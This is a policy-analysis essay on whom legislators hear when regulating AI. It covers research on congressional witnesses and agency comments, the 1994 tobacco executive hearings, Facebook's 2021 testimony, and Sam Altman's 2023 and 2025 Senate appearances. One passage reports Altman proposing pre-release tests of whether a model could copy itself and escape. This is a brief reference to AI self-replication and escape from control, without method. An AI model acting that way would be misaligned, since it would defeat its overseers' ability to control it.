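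Geddes's interviews also cast doubt on how much the open call for written evidence helps a developer's critics. Several interviewees admitted that they couldn't find time to read hundreds of submissions, and that work often falls to staff. A critic who isn't called to testify may therefore reach MPs only through a staff summary. In *Good Evidence*, Geddes (2023) reported that staff are also under intense time pressure and, according to some officials, have too little training in using quantitative data. That would make it harder for them to assess pages of test scores from a developer.

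The British figures come from one session more than a decade ago. They record only who the witnesses were, so they can't show whether a committee would have learned more from different people.

### Measuring how analytical testimony is

Ban and colleagues tried to measure how much analytical information witnesses gave in House hearings, using transcripts from 1997 to 2016. They defined analytical information as checkable statements about a policy, rather than anecdotes or opinions. They listed 134 word stems and symbols that tend to appear in such statements, such as "cost", "estim", "percent" and the dollar sign. They then calculated the share of each witness's words that were on the list and compared types of witness, controlling for the committee, the subject and other features of the hearing.

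Government officials and researchers had the highest shares of keywords, while members of the public and religious representatives had the lowest. The gap was modest. In testimony of average length, about 1,900 words, an official would use about 32 more of the keywords than a member of the public.

To check the measure, two research assistants read pairs of paragraphs and picked the more analytical one in each. Scores based on their choices correlated at 0.6 with the keyword shares. That is high enough for comparing large groups but not for judging an individual witness, and the method is unreliable for short remarks. One of the highest-scoring statements in the transcripts was a witness's unfinished question: "Well, when you say higher costs, higher costs overall or higher costs".

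The measure also doesn't account for whether a statement is true or what the witness left out, which is a more serious limit for this question. A developer that disclosed only favourable results would score very well if it gave a percentage for each. The study gives committees some reason to expect technical content from officials and academics, but it doesn't show that committees learn little from companies.

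### What shapes the chair's choices

Using the same dataset, Ban and colleagues compared House hearings on a specific bill with legislative hearings that had no bill attached. When there was a bill, committees called more witnesses of more types. Labor unions, trade associations and membership groups made up a larger share of them, and officials, researchers and companies a smaller share. The researchers think this is because chairs look for expertise before they take a position, and afterwards want to know who will support or oppose the bill.

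If AI hearings follow this pattern, developers will be relatively more prominent early on, while members are still deciding which problems a law should address. A broader panel at the hearing on the bill could come too late to add an option that nobody raised at the start. A count of witnesses over the whole inquiry would not show when each group testified.

Party politics also affects whom the majority wants to hear. When the president's opponents controlled the House, the share of witnesses from federal agencies fell by 2.6 percentage points, or 7.5% of its average level. The share from universities and think tanks rose by about two points, a fifth of its average. The drop in agency witnesses was concentrated on subjects the president had emphasized in State of the Union addresses. If the same pattern held for AI, committees would call fewer government experts when Congress and the president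 most disagreed about it.

Officials who testify may not be neutral. A working paper by Ban, Park and You (2022) on officials who appeared between 1961 and 2018 reports that partisan incentives affect the amount and quality of the information they share. A government tester has no shares in the developer, but may work for an administration that has promised to help or restrain the industry. Ban, Park and You argue more broadly in their book *Hearings on the Hill* that partisanship and close competition for control of government let party leaders and interest groups influence what Congress hears.

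For a committee that wants independent experts, the most useful finding is that committees invited fewer outside scientists after losing the advice of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Congress set up the OTA in 1972 to advise it on science and technology, and the new Republican majority in the House abolished it in 1995.

Ban and colleagues compared the two House committees that had relied most on the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), the Science Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee, with other committees before and after the OTA closed. The share of witnesses from universities and think tanks fell by at least 24% in those two committees relative to the others. This is probably because committees need staff to find suitable scientists, read their work and prepare them for hearings. OTA staff had helped committees judge competing experts, and Congress cut the committees'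 own staff at the same time as it closed the OTA.

Only two committees were in the affected group, so some other change in 1995 could account for part of the drop. The study also doesn't show that company witnesses filled the empty places. But it does suggest that a legislature can't easily make up for a lack of technical staff by calling outside experts, because it needs such staff to choose them.

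### What commenters on AI rules cite

None of this research is specific to AI. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), the closest large study that is about AI, examines written comments to US federal agencies. An agency that proposes a rule generally has to invite public comments and consider them before it decides. These comments differ from testimony to legislators because anyone can send one without an invitation, and no politician questions the author about it afterwards. But they show what companies choose to put in writing when they want to influence AI policy.

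The researchers collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from 10 agencies. They removed attachments, comments shorter than two pages and near-identical letters from mass campaigns, which left 2,664 comments. Individuals wrote most of the short comments, so the results mainly describe organizations. The researchers then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. On comments that people had annotated by hand, the model found 81% to 90% of the citations, depending on their format, and about four-fifths of what it extracted was correct.

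A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. The table shows how other commenters compared at equal length, with business as 1.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.2* |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8* |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1* | 3.3 |
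| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

*Not statistically distinguishable from business.

Businesses cited less than every other kind of organization, and they mostly cited websites. According to the paper's summary, universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and more legal sources than businesses did. The difference in research is clear for all three, but the difference in legal sources is clear only for civil society groups.

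Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses. Tran and colleagues suggest that the two divide the work, with companies writing from experience and their associations supplying the legal argument. Counting the two as unrelated would understate how much evidence the industry had put forward. The same could happen at a hearing where a developer and its trade association both testify.

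In the same study, about half of business comments cited their own organization's work at least once, a share not reliably different from that of other groups. In this part of the analysis, 38 of the 779 commenters accounted for 55% of all self-citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society groups, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade associations or coalitions.

Of the research that universities cited, 40% was their own, compared with 16% for businesses. These figures don't support the researchers' statement in their discussion that businesses most often refer to their own research. When businesses did cite their own research, 64% of it was in preprints, papers that had not yet gone through peer review, compared with 38.5% for universities. The researchers treat this difference as a lead for further study.

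### Why fewer citations may not mean less influence

Tran and colleagues designed the study partly to look for "information capture", in which regulated companies gain control over a regulator by supplying large volumes of complex technical material. If companies were doing this through comments on AI policy, business comments should have been the densest, but they were the least dense of any organized group. The researchers conclude that comments alone offer little support for the theory.

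The word "alone" matters because the paper also says that AI companies have an enormous advantage over other groups in the media, in lobbying and in testimony to Congress, for which it cites Leach's study of Senate AI hearings. A company that can talk to members of Congress directly may have little reason to write a carefully sourced comment.

Citations are also a poor measure of what a developer knows. A developer has nothing to cite for an unpublished test result, whereas outside researchers mostly have only published work to go on. Fewer citations in business comments could therefore mean that companies offered either bare assertions or first-hand knowledge. The study can't distinguish between the two because it didn't examine how commenters used their sources. It also has no data on whether the agencies took notice.

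The paper's evidence doesn't fully support its description of civil society groups as "honest brokers" who widen the range of options open to a regulator. These groups cited many kinds of sources, but a campaign group can cite a court ruling, a government report and ten research papers in support of a single demand. The researchers acknowledge that their data don't record which options a comment endorses.

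Interviews can reveal forms of influence that documents don't record. Wei and colleagues used them in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) to study how companies might capture AI policy. Tran and colleagues cite that paper to support the claim that regulators rely heavily on technical expertise that the regulated companies are often best placed to produce. However, interviews record what informed people believe about influence and can't measure how often it succeeds. These interviews also predate the AI hearings of 2026.

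Better evidence may not persuade both parties. *Partisan Disparities in the Use of Science in Policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) compared the research cited by congressional committees and think tanks on each side of American politics. According to Tran and colleagues, only 5% of the cited papers were cited by both sides. Some of that gap could arise because the parties care about different subjects. Still, a committee can't assume that an academic whom one party considers authoritative will have much influence on the other.

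### Whether different witnesses would change the law

None of these studies tests whether changing the witness list changes the law. There is some evidence that hearings matter, but it does not isolate the effect of the witnesses. Ban and colleagues cite work by Burstein (1999) and by Baumgartner and Jones (1993), which found that information aired at hearings, and conflicts between witnesses over how to frame an issue, had affected legislation. Geddes cites a study by Benton and Russell (2013) of seven British select committees between 1997 and 2010, which found that governments accepted 40% of the committees' recommendations, but only 14% of those that called for large changes.

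That effect would be hard to isolate because chairs choose the witnesses. A chair who already wants strict rules for AI will probably invite more of the developers' critics and then write a stricter bill. A researcher who compared many committees would therefore find a correlation between critical witnesses and strict bills, even if no witness had changed a vote. A convincing test would need witness lists that differed for reasons unrelated to the chair's preferences. The closure of the OTA comes fairly close to meeting that condition, but the study of it measured who testified afterwards, not what Congress passed.

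The committee's report is the best available sign of whose account members relied on, but it may also mislead. Love (2026), whose work Tran and colleagues summarize, examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, it made no accompanying change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups, apparently to make their decisions easier to defend in court. Legislative committees have less reason to fear a lawsuit, but they too may cite a developer at length out of politeness or to show that they listened. A report that adopts the developer's figures or list of options is better evidence of reliance than one that only mentions the developer's testimony.

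These studies also do not check whether interested witnesses told the truth. Ban and colleagues counted keywords, Geddes counted affiliations, and Tran and colleagues counted sources. To check that, someone has to compare what a company told legislators with what it knew at the time, which is usually possible only after internal documents come out or an employee talks.

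## Tobacco companies in 1994 and Facebook in 2021

Internal documents from the American tobacco industry and Facebook became public, so anyone can compare what those companies told Congress with what their own researchers had told them. Critics of AI developers often cite both cases, but the two differ considerably in how the evidence reached legislators and how clear it was.

### Seven executives under oath

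On 14 April 1994, the heads of seven US tobacco companies testified to the House subcommittee on health and the environment, chaired by Henry Waxman, a California Democrat. They had accepted written invitations. The session was public, and the executives took an oath together with the scientists and production managers they had brought, according to *Nicotine and Tobacco*, a transcript on the website of the PBS documentary series *Frontline*.

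The tobacco executives testified after their critics. David Kessler, the head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had testified on 25 March about nicotine patents and a study that Philip Morris had allegedly suppressed, and the executives came to answer him. No outside scientist sat beside them, so it was left to members of Congress to contradict them.

William Campbell of Philip Morris said that his company did not add nicotine to its cigarettes or independently control the level, and he compared smokers to coffee drinkers. He also denied that the company had suppressed its scientist's research, saying that the scientist had published related papers. He said the manuscript showed that rats would give themselves nicotine, but not that they became physically dependent on it. Members could check his description of the manuscript because Kessler had given it to them.

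Waxman asked James Johnston of R.J. Reynolds whether he accepted the Surgeon General's estimate that smoking killed more than 400,000 Americans a year. Johnston did not, and objected that a computer had generated the number. He said smoking "may" cause lung cancer. Andrew Tisch of Lorillard stood by an earlier statement that he did not believe smoking caused cancer.

Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, then asked each executive, "Do you believe nicotine is not addictive?" According to the second part of Frontline's transcript, five of the seven said they believed that nicotine was not addictive, and Joseph Taddeo of U.S. Tobacco said he did not believe that nicotine or his products were addictive. Johnston said that cigarettes did not meet "the classic definitions of addiction" because they did not intoxicate anyone, and Wyden told him that he would take that as a no.

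The exchange made excellent television, but Wyden's question was a poor one. He asked what each executive believed, which only that executive could know. If he had asked a factual question, such as whether any scientist at the company had concluded that nicotine was addictive, a false answer would have been much easier to prove.

Having seven witnesses from rival companies added very little, as the theory of advisers with the same bias predicts. Edward Horrigan of Liggett said he would repeat points the others had made to show the industry's "uniform sense of responsibility". Evidence at a later trial showed that the manufacturers had also limited their rivalry by agreeing in the 1950s not to suggest that one brand was less dangerous than another.

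Under pressure, the executives agreed to hand over their animal research, notes and internal memos, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Cigarette Chiefs Steadfastly Deny Smoking Kills* (1994). These were more useful to members than the executives' opinions. When Johnston refused to release material he considered a trade secret, he was threatened with a subpoena.

### What the companies' own people had written

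The most damaging papers came from Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked with the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, who had secretly copied about 4,000 pages of the company's documents. A lawyer hand-delivered a set to Waxman in May 1994, and the New York Times published some of them on 7 May, according to the timeline in Frontline's *The Criminal Case*. The papers included a 1963 memo in which Brown & Williamson's general counsel wrote that the company was in the business of "selling nicotine, an addictive drug".

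Jeffrey Wigand, whom Brown & Williamson had fired as its head of research in 1993, could explain such papers. In a 1995 deposition he said that the company's chief executive, Thomas Sandefur, had lied to Congress about his belief, according to Bergman and Zill's *The Criminal Case Against the Tobacco Industry*. Wigand had also met secretly with FDA officials and told them that the company had developed a tobacco plant with twice the usual nicotine, and that they should look for the patent in Brazil, in Portuguese. Without an insider's help, investigators would probably not have thought to ask for that document. But Wigand was in a bitter dispute with his former employer, so he too was an interested witness. His account carried more weight because investigators could check it.

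Much of the remaining evidence came out through lawsuits. In *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit summarized what a trial judge had learned from internal documents and former employees. One of the main witnesses, William Farone, had worked as a scientist at Philip Morris for 18 years. The table compares some of this evidence with the testimony of April 1994.

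| What executives told the subcommittee | What the later evidence showed |
|---|---|
| Nicotine is not addictive (as a belief, from six of the seven) | Farone said that executives, scientists and marketing staff at Philip Morris widely accepted that nicotine was the main cause of addiction to smoking. |
| Philip Morris does not manipulate or independently control nicotine levels (Campbell) | The trial judge found that the companies designed cigarettes to deliver enough nicotine to create and sustain addiction. |
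| Nobody has proved that smoking causes cancer (Campbell) | Farone had never spoken to a Philip Morris scientist who said that smoking did not cause disease. |
| The published nicotine figures do not mislead smokers (Campbell) | Farone said that colleagues tried to stop the company from publicly acknowledging that smokers of "light" brands made up for the lower nicotine. |

### The perjury inquiry and the fraud judgment

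In July 1994 the Justice Department opened an inquiry into possible perjury. That December Marty Meehan, a Democratic congressman and former prosecutor, sent the department a 111-page memo arguing that the evidence "strongly suggests" perjury at the April hearing. PBS has published his covering letter. By 1996 prosecutors had widened the inquiry and subpoenaed about a dozen tobacco employees to testify before a grand jury, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Widens Tobacco Industry Inquiry*.

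Bergman and Zill report that prosecutors eventually dropped the perjury theory because it is so hard to prosecute anyone for a "belief". The prosecutors turned to possible fraud and to what Brown & Williamson had told the FDA. One investigator complained that the tobacco industry supplied fewer informants than the Mafia did. In September 1999 the Department of Justice announced in *United States Sues Cigarette Companies to Recover Federal Health Care Costs* (1999) that its Criminal Division had no pending investigations of the industry. None of the seven executives was charged over the testimony.

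The government opened a civil case in the same announcement and had much more success with it. The case relied heavily on the companies' internal documents, and the Department of Justice credited earlier lawsuits by the states with forcing out millions of pages. The trial lasted nine months, with 84 live witnesses and almost 14,000 exhibits. In August 2006 the judge found that the companies had run a decades-long scheme to defraud smokers, in which they suppressed research, destroyed documents and falsely denied that smoking caused disease, that nicotine was addictive and that they controlled nicotine delivery. She rejected the government's claim that they had deliberately chosen not to sell feasible, less hazardous cigarettes.

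The companies argued on appeal that "addiction" was an ambiguous word and that they had kept to an older definition, much as Johnston had in 1994. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit rejected this argument because the trial judge had found that the companies used the old definition to mislead people about how hard it is to quit, and even a partly true statement can be fraudulent if it is meant to mislead.

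However, the companies were not held liable for what they had told Congress. The trial judge excluded six alleged acts of fraud, all of them congressional testimony, under a doctrine that protects attempts to influence government. The appeals court said the doctrine doesn't cover deliberate falsehoods, but it had plenty of other evidence and did not decide whether the judge had been right to exclude the testimony.

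So the oath produced no convictions, and members learned almost nothing about nicotine that the Surgeon General hadn't already told them. The testimony mattered because it put each company's position on record, with a named executive stating it under oath on a known date. Once the documents came out, anyone could see how the testimony differed from them. Without the documents, the hearing would have been another disagreement between the industry and its critics.

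Congress was slow to act. Republicans won the House in November 1994, and Waxman lost his chairmanship. Thomas Bliley, who represented a tobacco-growing district in Virginia and had defended the companies at the hearing, took over the full committee. When industry executives returned to testify in January 1998, the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids pointed out in *Tobacco Under Oath* (1998) that they would now have to deal with internal documents and with admissions by Liggett, which had broken with the other companies. This time the executives said that nicotine was addictive under current definitions and that smoking might cause cancer. Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco products in 2009, fifteen years after the 1994 hearing.

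### Facebook and the research on teenagers

In Facebook's case, the documents came first. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal began publishing stories based on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied before she left. According to one 2019 slide, Instagram, which Facebook owned, made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls.

Antigone Davis, Facebook's global head of safety, testified to the Senate subcommittee on consumer protection on 30 September, and Haugen followed on 5 October. Each was the only witness that day, so they never answered each other directly. But senators had some of the research in front of them when they questioned Davis, so she could hardly deny that it existed. She argued that the Journal had misrepresented it, and said that Facebook was looking for ways to release more research, but she did not commit the company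 to releasing all of it.

Shortly before the hearing, Facebook had objected that the one-in-three figure described only girls who already reported body image problems. It also said that for 11 of the 12 problems on one slide, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who had the problem said Instagram made it better than said it made it worse. Some of the research, it added, had only about 40 participants, and none of it was designed to show cause and effect.

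These were fair points, but the last also weakens Facebook's own case, because a survey that can't show that Instagram harms girls also can't show that it comforts them. The company held the underlying data and had published only two of the slide decks, with its own notes added, so senators had no good way to settle the argument.

Haugen told senators that Facebook's systems, which rank posts by the reactions they are likely to get, could lead a child from healthy recipes to material promoting anorexia. She said she hadn't worked on child safety. During the hearing a Facebook spokesman wrote on Twitter that she had no direct knowledge of the subject from her job, and Senator Marsha Blackburn invited him to testify. On teenagers, Haugen mainly explained other people's research, though she knew first-hand how the company worked.

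The Davis hearing showed how Facebook wanted people to read its research, and Haugen's showed that the company's researchers had warned of harm to some girls and that it had much more material than it had released. Neither session showed how much harm Instagram causes overall. Blackburn and the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, later introduced a bill on children's online safety. The Senate passed a version by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

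### How well the comparison fits AI

Like the tobacco companies, AI developers hold research that outsiders can't see. The Department of Justice alleged that one cigarette company decided in 1963 not to tell the Surgeon General what it knew about nicotine. His 1964 report did not find nicotine addictive, and the office did not conclude that it was until 1988. A developer that withheld a bad test result could delay regulators in the same way, though perhaps by months rather than decades, because outsiders can test a model themselves once they have access.

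The tobacco executives denied a harm that outside scientists had already established. AI developers, by contrast, publish risk assessments of their models, and several have told legislators that the technology is dangerous. A committee looking for an AI version of the 1963 memo may find that the company has already published something just as alarming. The committee would probably learn more by comparing the published assessment with the records behind it, to see which tests the company left out and whether its staff objected to the release.

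Many claims about AI risk are also forecasts. Epidemiologists could estimate how many smokers had died, but nobody can count the victims of a model that doesn't exist yet. Internal documents can't show that a prediction is false, but they are still useful because they can show that a chief executive told the board one thing and a committee another.

Facebook's internal research is a better match for what AI developers hold than the tobacco companies' research is, because it was ambiguous and both sides could quote from it. Staff at an AI developer are likely to disagree about risk, so a leaked message may show only what one worried engineer thought. Legislators would need a former employee to tell them that a study exists, but they would also need the full study and somebody independent to interpret it. Former staff of AI companies have testified to legislators since at least September 2024,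 when some appeared before a Senate subcommittee.

Tobacco companies published tar and nicotine figures from a standard machine test, and Campbell defended those figures at the hearing. But smokers of low-tar "light" brands took deeper and more frequent puffs than the machine did, to get the nicotine they wanted, and for some time the companies understood this better than the government did. A developer could similarly publish an accurate score from a standard safety test while knowing that customers use the model in ways the test doesn't cover. If members asked only whether the score was correct, a truthful answer would mislead them.

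Both cases also show why a company might choose not to study the effects of its own products. Tisch told Waxman's subcommittee that Lorillard had done no research on the physiological or psychological effects of nicotine, so it had no such study to hand over. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, complained after Haugen's testimony that attacking companies for studying their own effects would teach them that it was safer not to. His argument was self-serving, but the incentive is real. If legislators treat every bad internal result as a scandal and never ask what a company failed to test, developers that run fewer tests will face easier hearings.

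## OpenAI's chief executive before the US Senate, 2023 and 2025

Even without leaked internal documents, legislators can compare a company's testimony with what it told them earlier. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that a government agency should license the most capable AI models. Two years later he told a Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". Both hearings were public, but the chairs had different aims and called very different witnesses to testify with him.

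### A request for a licence

The Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law met on 16 May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Richard Blumenthal chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. Altman testified with Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had founded AI companies and become a prominent critic of the field. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), a rush transcript of the hearing, shows that Blumenthal swore in all three, as is the Judiciary Committee's custom. Altman spoke first and Marcus last, and senators then questioned them in seven-minute rounds.

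John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness which two or three rules they would make if they were "queen or king for a day". Altman gave three:

1. A new agency would license any effort above a certain scale of capability, and could take the licence away.
2. A model would have to pass specific safety tests before release, for example on whether it could copy itself and escape.
3. Independent experts would audit whether models met the standards.

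Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked which models should need a license. Altman said that the computing power used to build a model would be easiest to measure, but that he would prefer a list of capabilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, doubted that any licensing scheme could cover so vast a technology. Altman told her that he wanted the scheme for systems approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and not for current models.

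Most senators liked what they heard. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he couldn't recall large companies ever coming to "plead with us to regulate them". Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared AI with nuclear power plants, which need a licence, and Altman agreed that AI should need one too. Montgomery, the industry witness who asked for less regulation, had a harder time. She did not want a new agency, and IBM preferred to have existing regulators enforce rules for particular high-risk uses of AI. Graham interrupted her several times and said he couldn't understand her position.

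The senators' ideas for regulating AI did not come only from OpenAI. Marcus also supported licences and an agency, according to the law firm Akin Gump's (2023) summary of the hearing, and Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, had introduced a bill for a commission on digital platforms the year before. In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley published an outline for a law with a licensing regime run by an independent body. It also included a right to sue AI companies, which Hawley had argued for at the hearing and Altman had not proposed. Congress never enacted the proposal.

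Kennedy also asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules he had proposed. "I love my current job," Altman replied. When Kennedy asked whether other people would be qualified, Altman offered to send recommendations. The exchange was good-humoured, but a senator was inviting a company that would need a licence to suggest who should issue licences. Later, Hawley said that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate". Blumenthal warned that companies would outmanoeuvre any agency that lacked scientific expertise.

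Kennedy came closest to asking for a declaration of interests when he asked whether Altman made a lot of money. Altman said he was paid enough for health insurance and had no equity in OpenAI. That answer didn't cover other investments whose value might depend on OpenAI.

### What a critic at the same table added

Marcus's most useful contribution was pointing out that Altman had not answered a question. Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and asked for his biggest nightmare. Altman talked only about jobs. Marcus then told the senators that he didn't think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never said what was. Given a second chance, Altman said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm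 to the world", which could happen "in a lot of different ways".

Marcus could do this because he knew Altman's public views, but he knew much less about OpenAI's models. He complained that outsiders had no idea what data OpenAI had used to train GPT-4, its latest model: "I guess Sam knows, but the rest of us do not." Hawley, whose turn it was to ask questions, moved on without asking Altman. Altman also said that OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for more than six months before releasing it, and no senator asked which tests had gone badly. The senators therefore got a good deal of policy advice from Altman but little of the private knowledge that is the best reason for calling a developer to testify.

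Follow-up questions did help on one point, advertising. Altman told Hawley that OpenAI "wouldn't have an ad-based business model", but when Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, later asked whether the company would ever carry advertisements, Altman said, "I wouldn't say never."

### Who spoke at the six hearings

The May session was the first of six that the subcommittee held on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines all six to see how the industry shaped senators' understanding of the technology. Leach classified the witnesses by affiliation, then went through 15 hours of testimony and grouped passages of one to six lines into recurring themes.

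The paper says that witnesses "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry, but its figures don't agree. The text counts industry representatives as ten of sixteen participants, yet it also says that 21 people testified, and the appendix lists 21. The industry's share depends on whom one counts:

| Who counts as industry | Witnesses out of 21 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Those whom Leach labels only as technology industry | 8 | 38% |
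| Also those with a second label, such as academia | 11 | 52% |
| Also former industry staff | 13 | 62% |

The last figure is close to ten in sixteen, but it includes former employees who came to criticize their old companies, and Marcus, who told senators not to trust the big technology companies. Even the eight had different interests. Only Altman and Dario Amodei of Anthropic ran companies known mainly for their own frontier models. Three others, who testified at a session on election deepfakes, headed small companies that could hope to sell detection tools if Congress passed strict rules.

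### Three arguments and how senators took them up

Leach identifies three ideas that industry witnesses often put forward and senators repeated. The first is that AI will bring enormous benefits. The second is that its development is inevitable. The third, which Leach calls AI nationalism, is that American companies are building technology that embodies American values, so heavy regulation would help China.

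The best evidence that senators repeated witnesses' claims concerns the benefits of AI. Altman told the subcommittee that OpenAI hoped to build tools that would one day help to cure cancer, but that its current systems couldn't do so. At the second hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", without that caveat. Leach finds that senators often dropped the uncertainty. The most extravagant claim in the paper, however, came from an academic, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who estimated the cash value of AGI at $14 quadrillion or more.

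Some of Leach's other examples are weaker, because the senator spoke before the industry witness:

| Idea | Industry witness | Senator |
|---|---|---|
| AI will bring enormous benefits | Altman, first hearing | Durbin, first hearing, before any witness had spoken |
| AI is inevitable | William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia, third hearing: the "genie" is out of the bottle | Booker, first hearing: nobody can put the "genie" back |
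| AI should follow American values, not China's | Rijul Gupta of Deep Media, fifth hearing | Chris Coons, first hearing |

Blumenthal, too, had mentioned curing cancer in his opening remarks in May, before Altman testified. These senators can't have picked up the ideas from the testimony that Leach compares with their remarks. They may have heard them from the industry elsewhere. Altman had dined with dozens of lawmakers the night before the hearing, and several told CNBC that they were impressed, according to PBS. Both Blumenthal and Booker referred to private conversations with him, and senators heard from developers again that autumn in closed forums. But they could equally have got the ideas from newspapers or reached them on their own.

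Thematic coding can show that senators and companies used similar arguments, but not that testimony changed a senator's mind. The paper also gives examples of each theme rather than counts, so readers can't tell how often senators disagreed.

Leach is a critic of the industry who regards AI as overhyped and harmful, and this sometimes affects the paper's reading of the evidence. Leach says that neither Altman nor Blumenthal was willing to consider regulation that would slow development or limit the companies' power. That is hard to reconcile with Altman's call for a licence that an agency could revoke. The claim fits better with Altman's response to an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He rejected a pause for a fixed period, and Blumenthal and Booker both said that a pause wouldn't happen. Marcus, who had signed the letter, also called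 a pause unrealistic.

### Former insiders in September 2024

The last of the six hearings, on 17 September 2024, heard from people who had worked inside AI companies or helped to govern them. William Saunders had worked on OpenAI's technical staff. Helen Toner had been on its board when it dismissed Altman in November 2023. The board said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Altman returned within days, and Toner left the board. Margaret Mitchell had been a research scientist at Google, and David Evan Harris had worked at Facebook.

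In his written testimony, Saunders said that for long periods he and hundreds of other OpenAI engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. Altman had not told senators this in 2023, and Marcus could not have. A committee could check the claim by demanding security records. Saunders also thought that AGI could arrive in as little as three years, but his experience at OpenAI did less to make that forecast reliable.

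Toner told senators that the leading companies were entirely serious about building AGI, a goal many people outside took for marketing. She could speak about how those companies made decisions and what their models did. She had also lost a bitter dispute with Altman, so senators had reason to seek corroboration for her claims, as they had for his. No current developer testified that day to confirm or dispute what the former insiders said.

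### Approval before release becomes "disastrous"

When Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, Republicans controlled it and Donald Trump was president. The Commerce Committee's hearing was openly deregulatory in purpose. The committee's chair, Ted Cruz of Texas, said in its announcement, *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025), that the hearing would examine how "removing regulatory barriers" could speed up innovation and secure American dominance. He chose witnesses to represent the industry's infrastructure, hardware and software.

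All four witnesses were company executives: Altman, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Brad Smith of Microsoft, and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, and Su told senators that AMD had "deep partnerships" with both companies. None of the other three had Marcus's reasons to challenge Altman. The official record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), shows no oath before the witnesses began.

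Cruz, the chair, framed the issue before any witness spoke. He contrasted America's light regulation of the early internet with Europe's heavier rules, and attacked a proposal for government guidance on AI as "seemingly something out of Orwell". He added that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported such ideas. Altman, again the first witness, followed Cruz's framing. He said that Cruz had inspired him to depart from his script, told a story about growing up with the internet, praised American innovation and said, "I do not want to live in Europe either."

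Altman told senators that prior government approval of models would be "disastrous" for America's position in the global AI race, according to Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025). Lima-Strong (2025), introducing a *Transcript* of the hearing, also saw a notable shift in posture by Altman and some other industry leaders. Goldman (2025) described the senators as mostly friendly and deferential in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S*.

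The witnesses did disagree about whether the country needed standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat, asked each of them. Su, Intrator and Smith said yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful," according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025). IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that he suggested the industry could work out the right standards for itself. Cantwell had asked for only a yes or no, so she learned little about why they disagreed.

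The hearing's influence on Congress is hard to see. Cruz had promised legislation to prevent "needless state overregulation", but less than two months later the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a long pause on state AI laws from a budget bill.

### New circumstances or a changed interest

The two positions conflict fairly directly. Altman's 2023 proposal applied only above a threshold, so he could have opposed an approval process for every model without contradicting himself. But he had also called for tests that a model must pass before release. When Welch said that nobody should build an AI system without a licence and independent testing, just as nobody builds a nuclear reactor without a licence, Altman called the comparison "a great analogy".

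OpenAI's public case in 2025 rested largely on competition with China. Altman told senators that ill-considered regulation must not slow America down, and he wrote in his statement that American-led AI built on democratic values had to prevail over authoritarian AI. In March 2025 OpenAI had asked the White House for a voluntary partnership between government and industry, and argued that burdensome state laws would help China. At the hearing Altman said the United States was still ahead but China was not far behind, according to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*.

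This explanation has two weaknesses. First, Altman supported the agency in 2023 even though he told Welch that it might slow American companies and let China move faster. Second, he had wanted licensing for systems approaching AGI, and in his 2025 written statement he expected AGI to arrive during Trump's term, so by his earlier reasoning the case for a licence had become more urgent. He did not mention the earlier proposal, or explain why he had dropped it, in either his opening remarks or his written statement in 2025.

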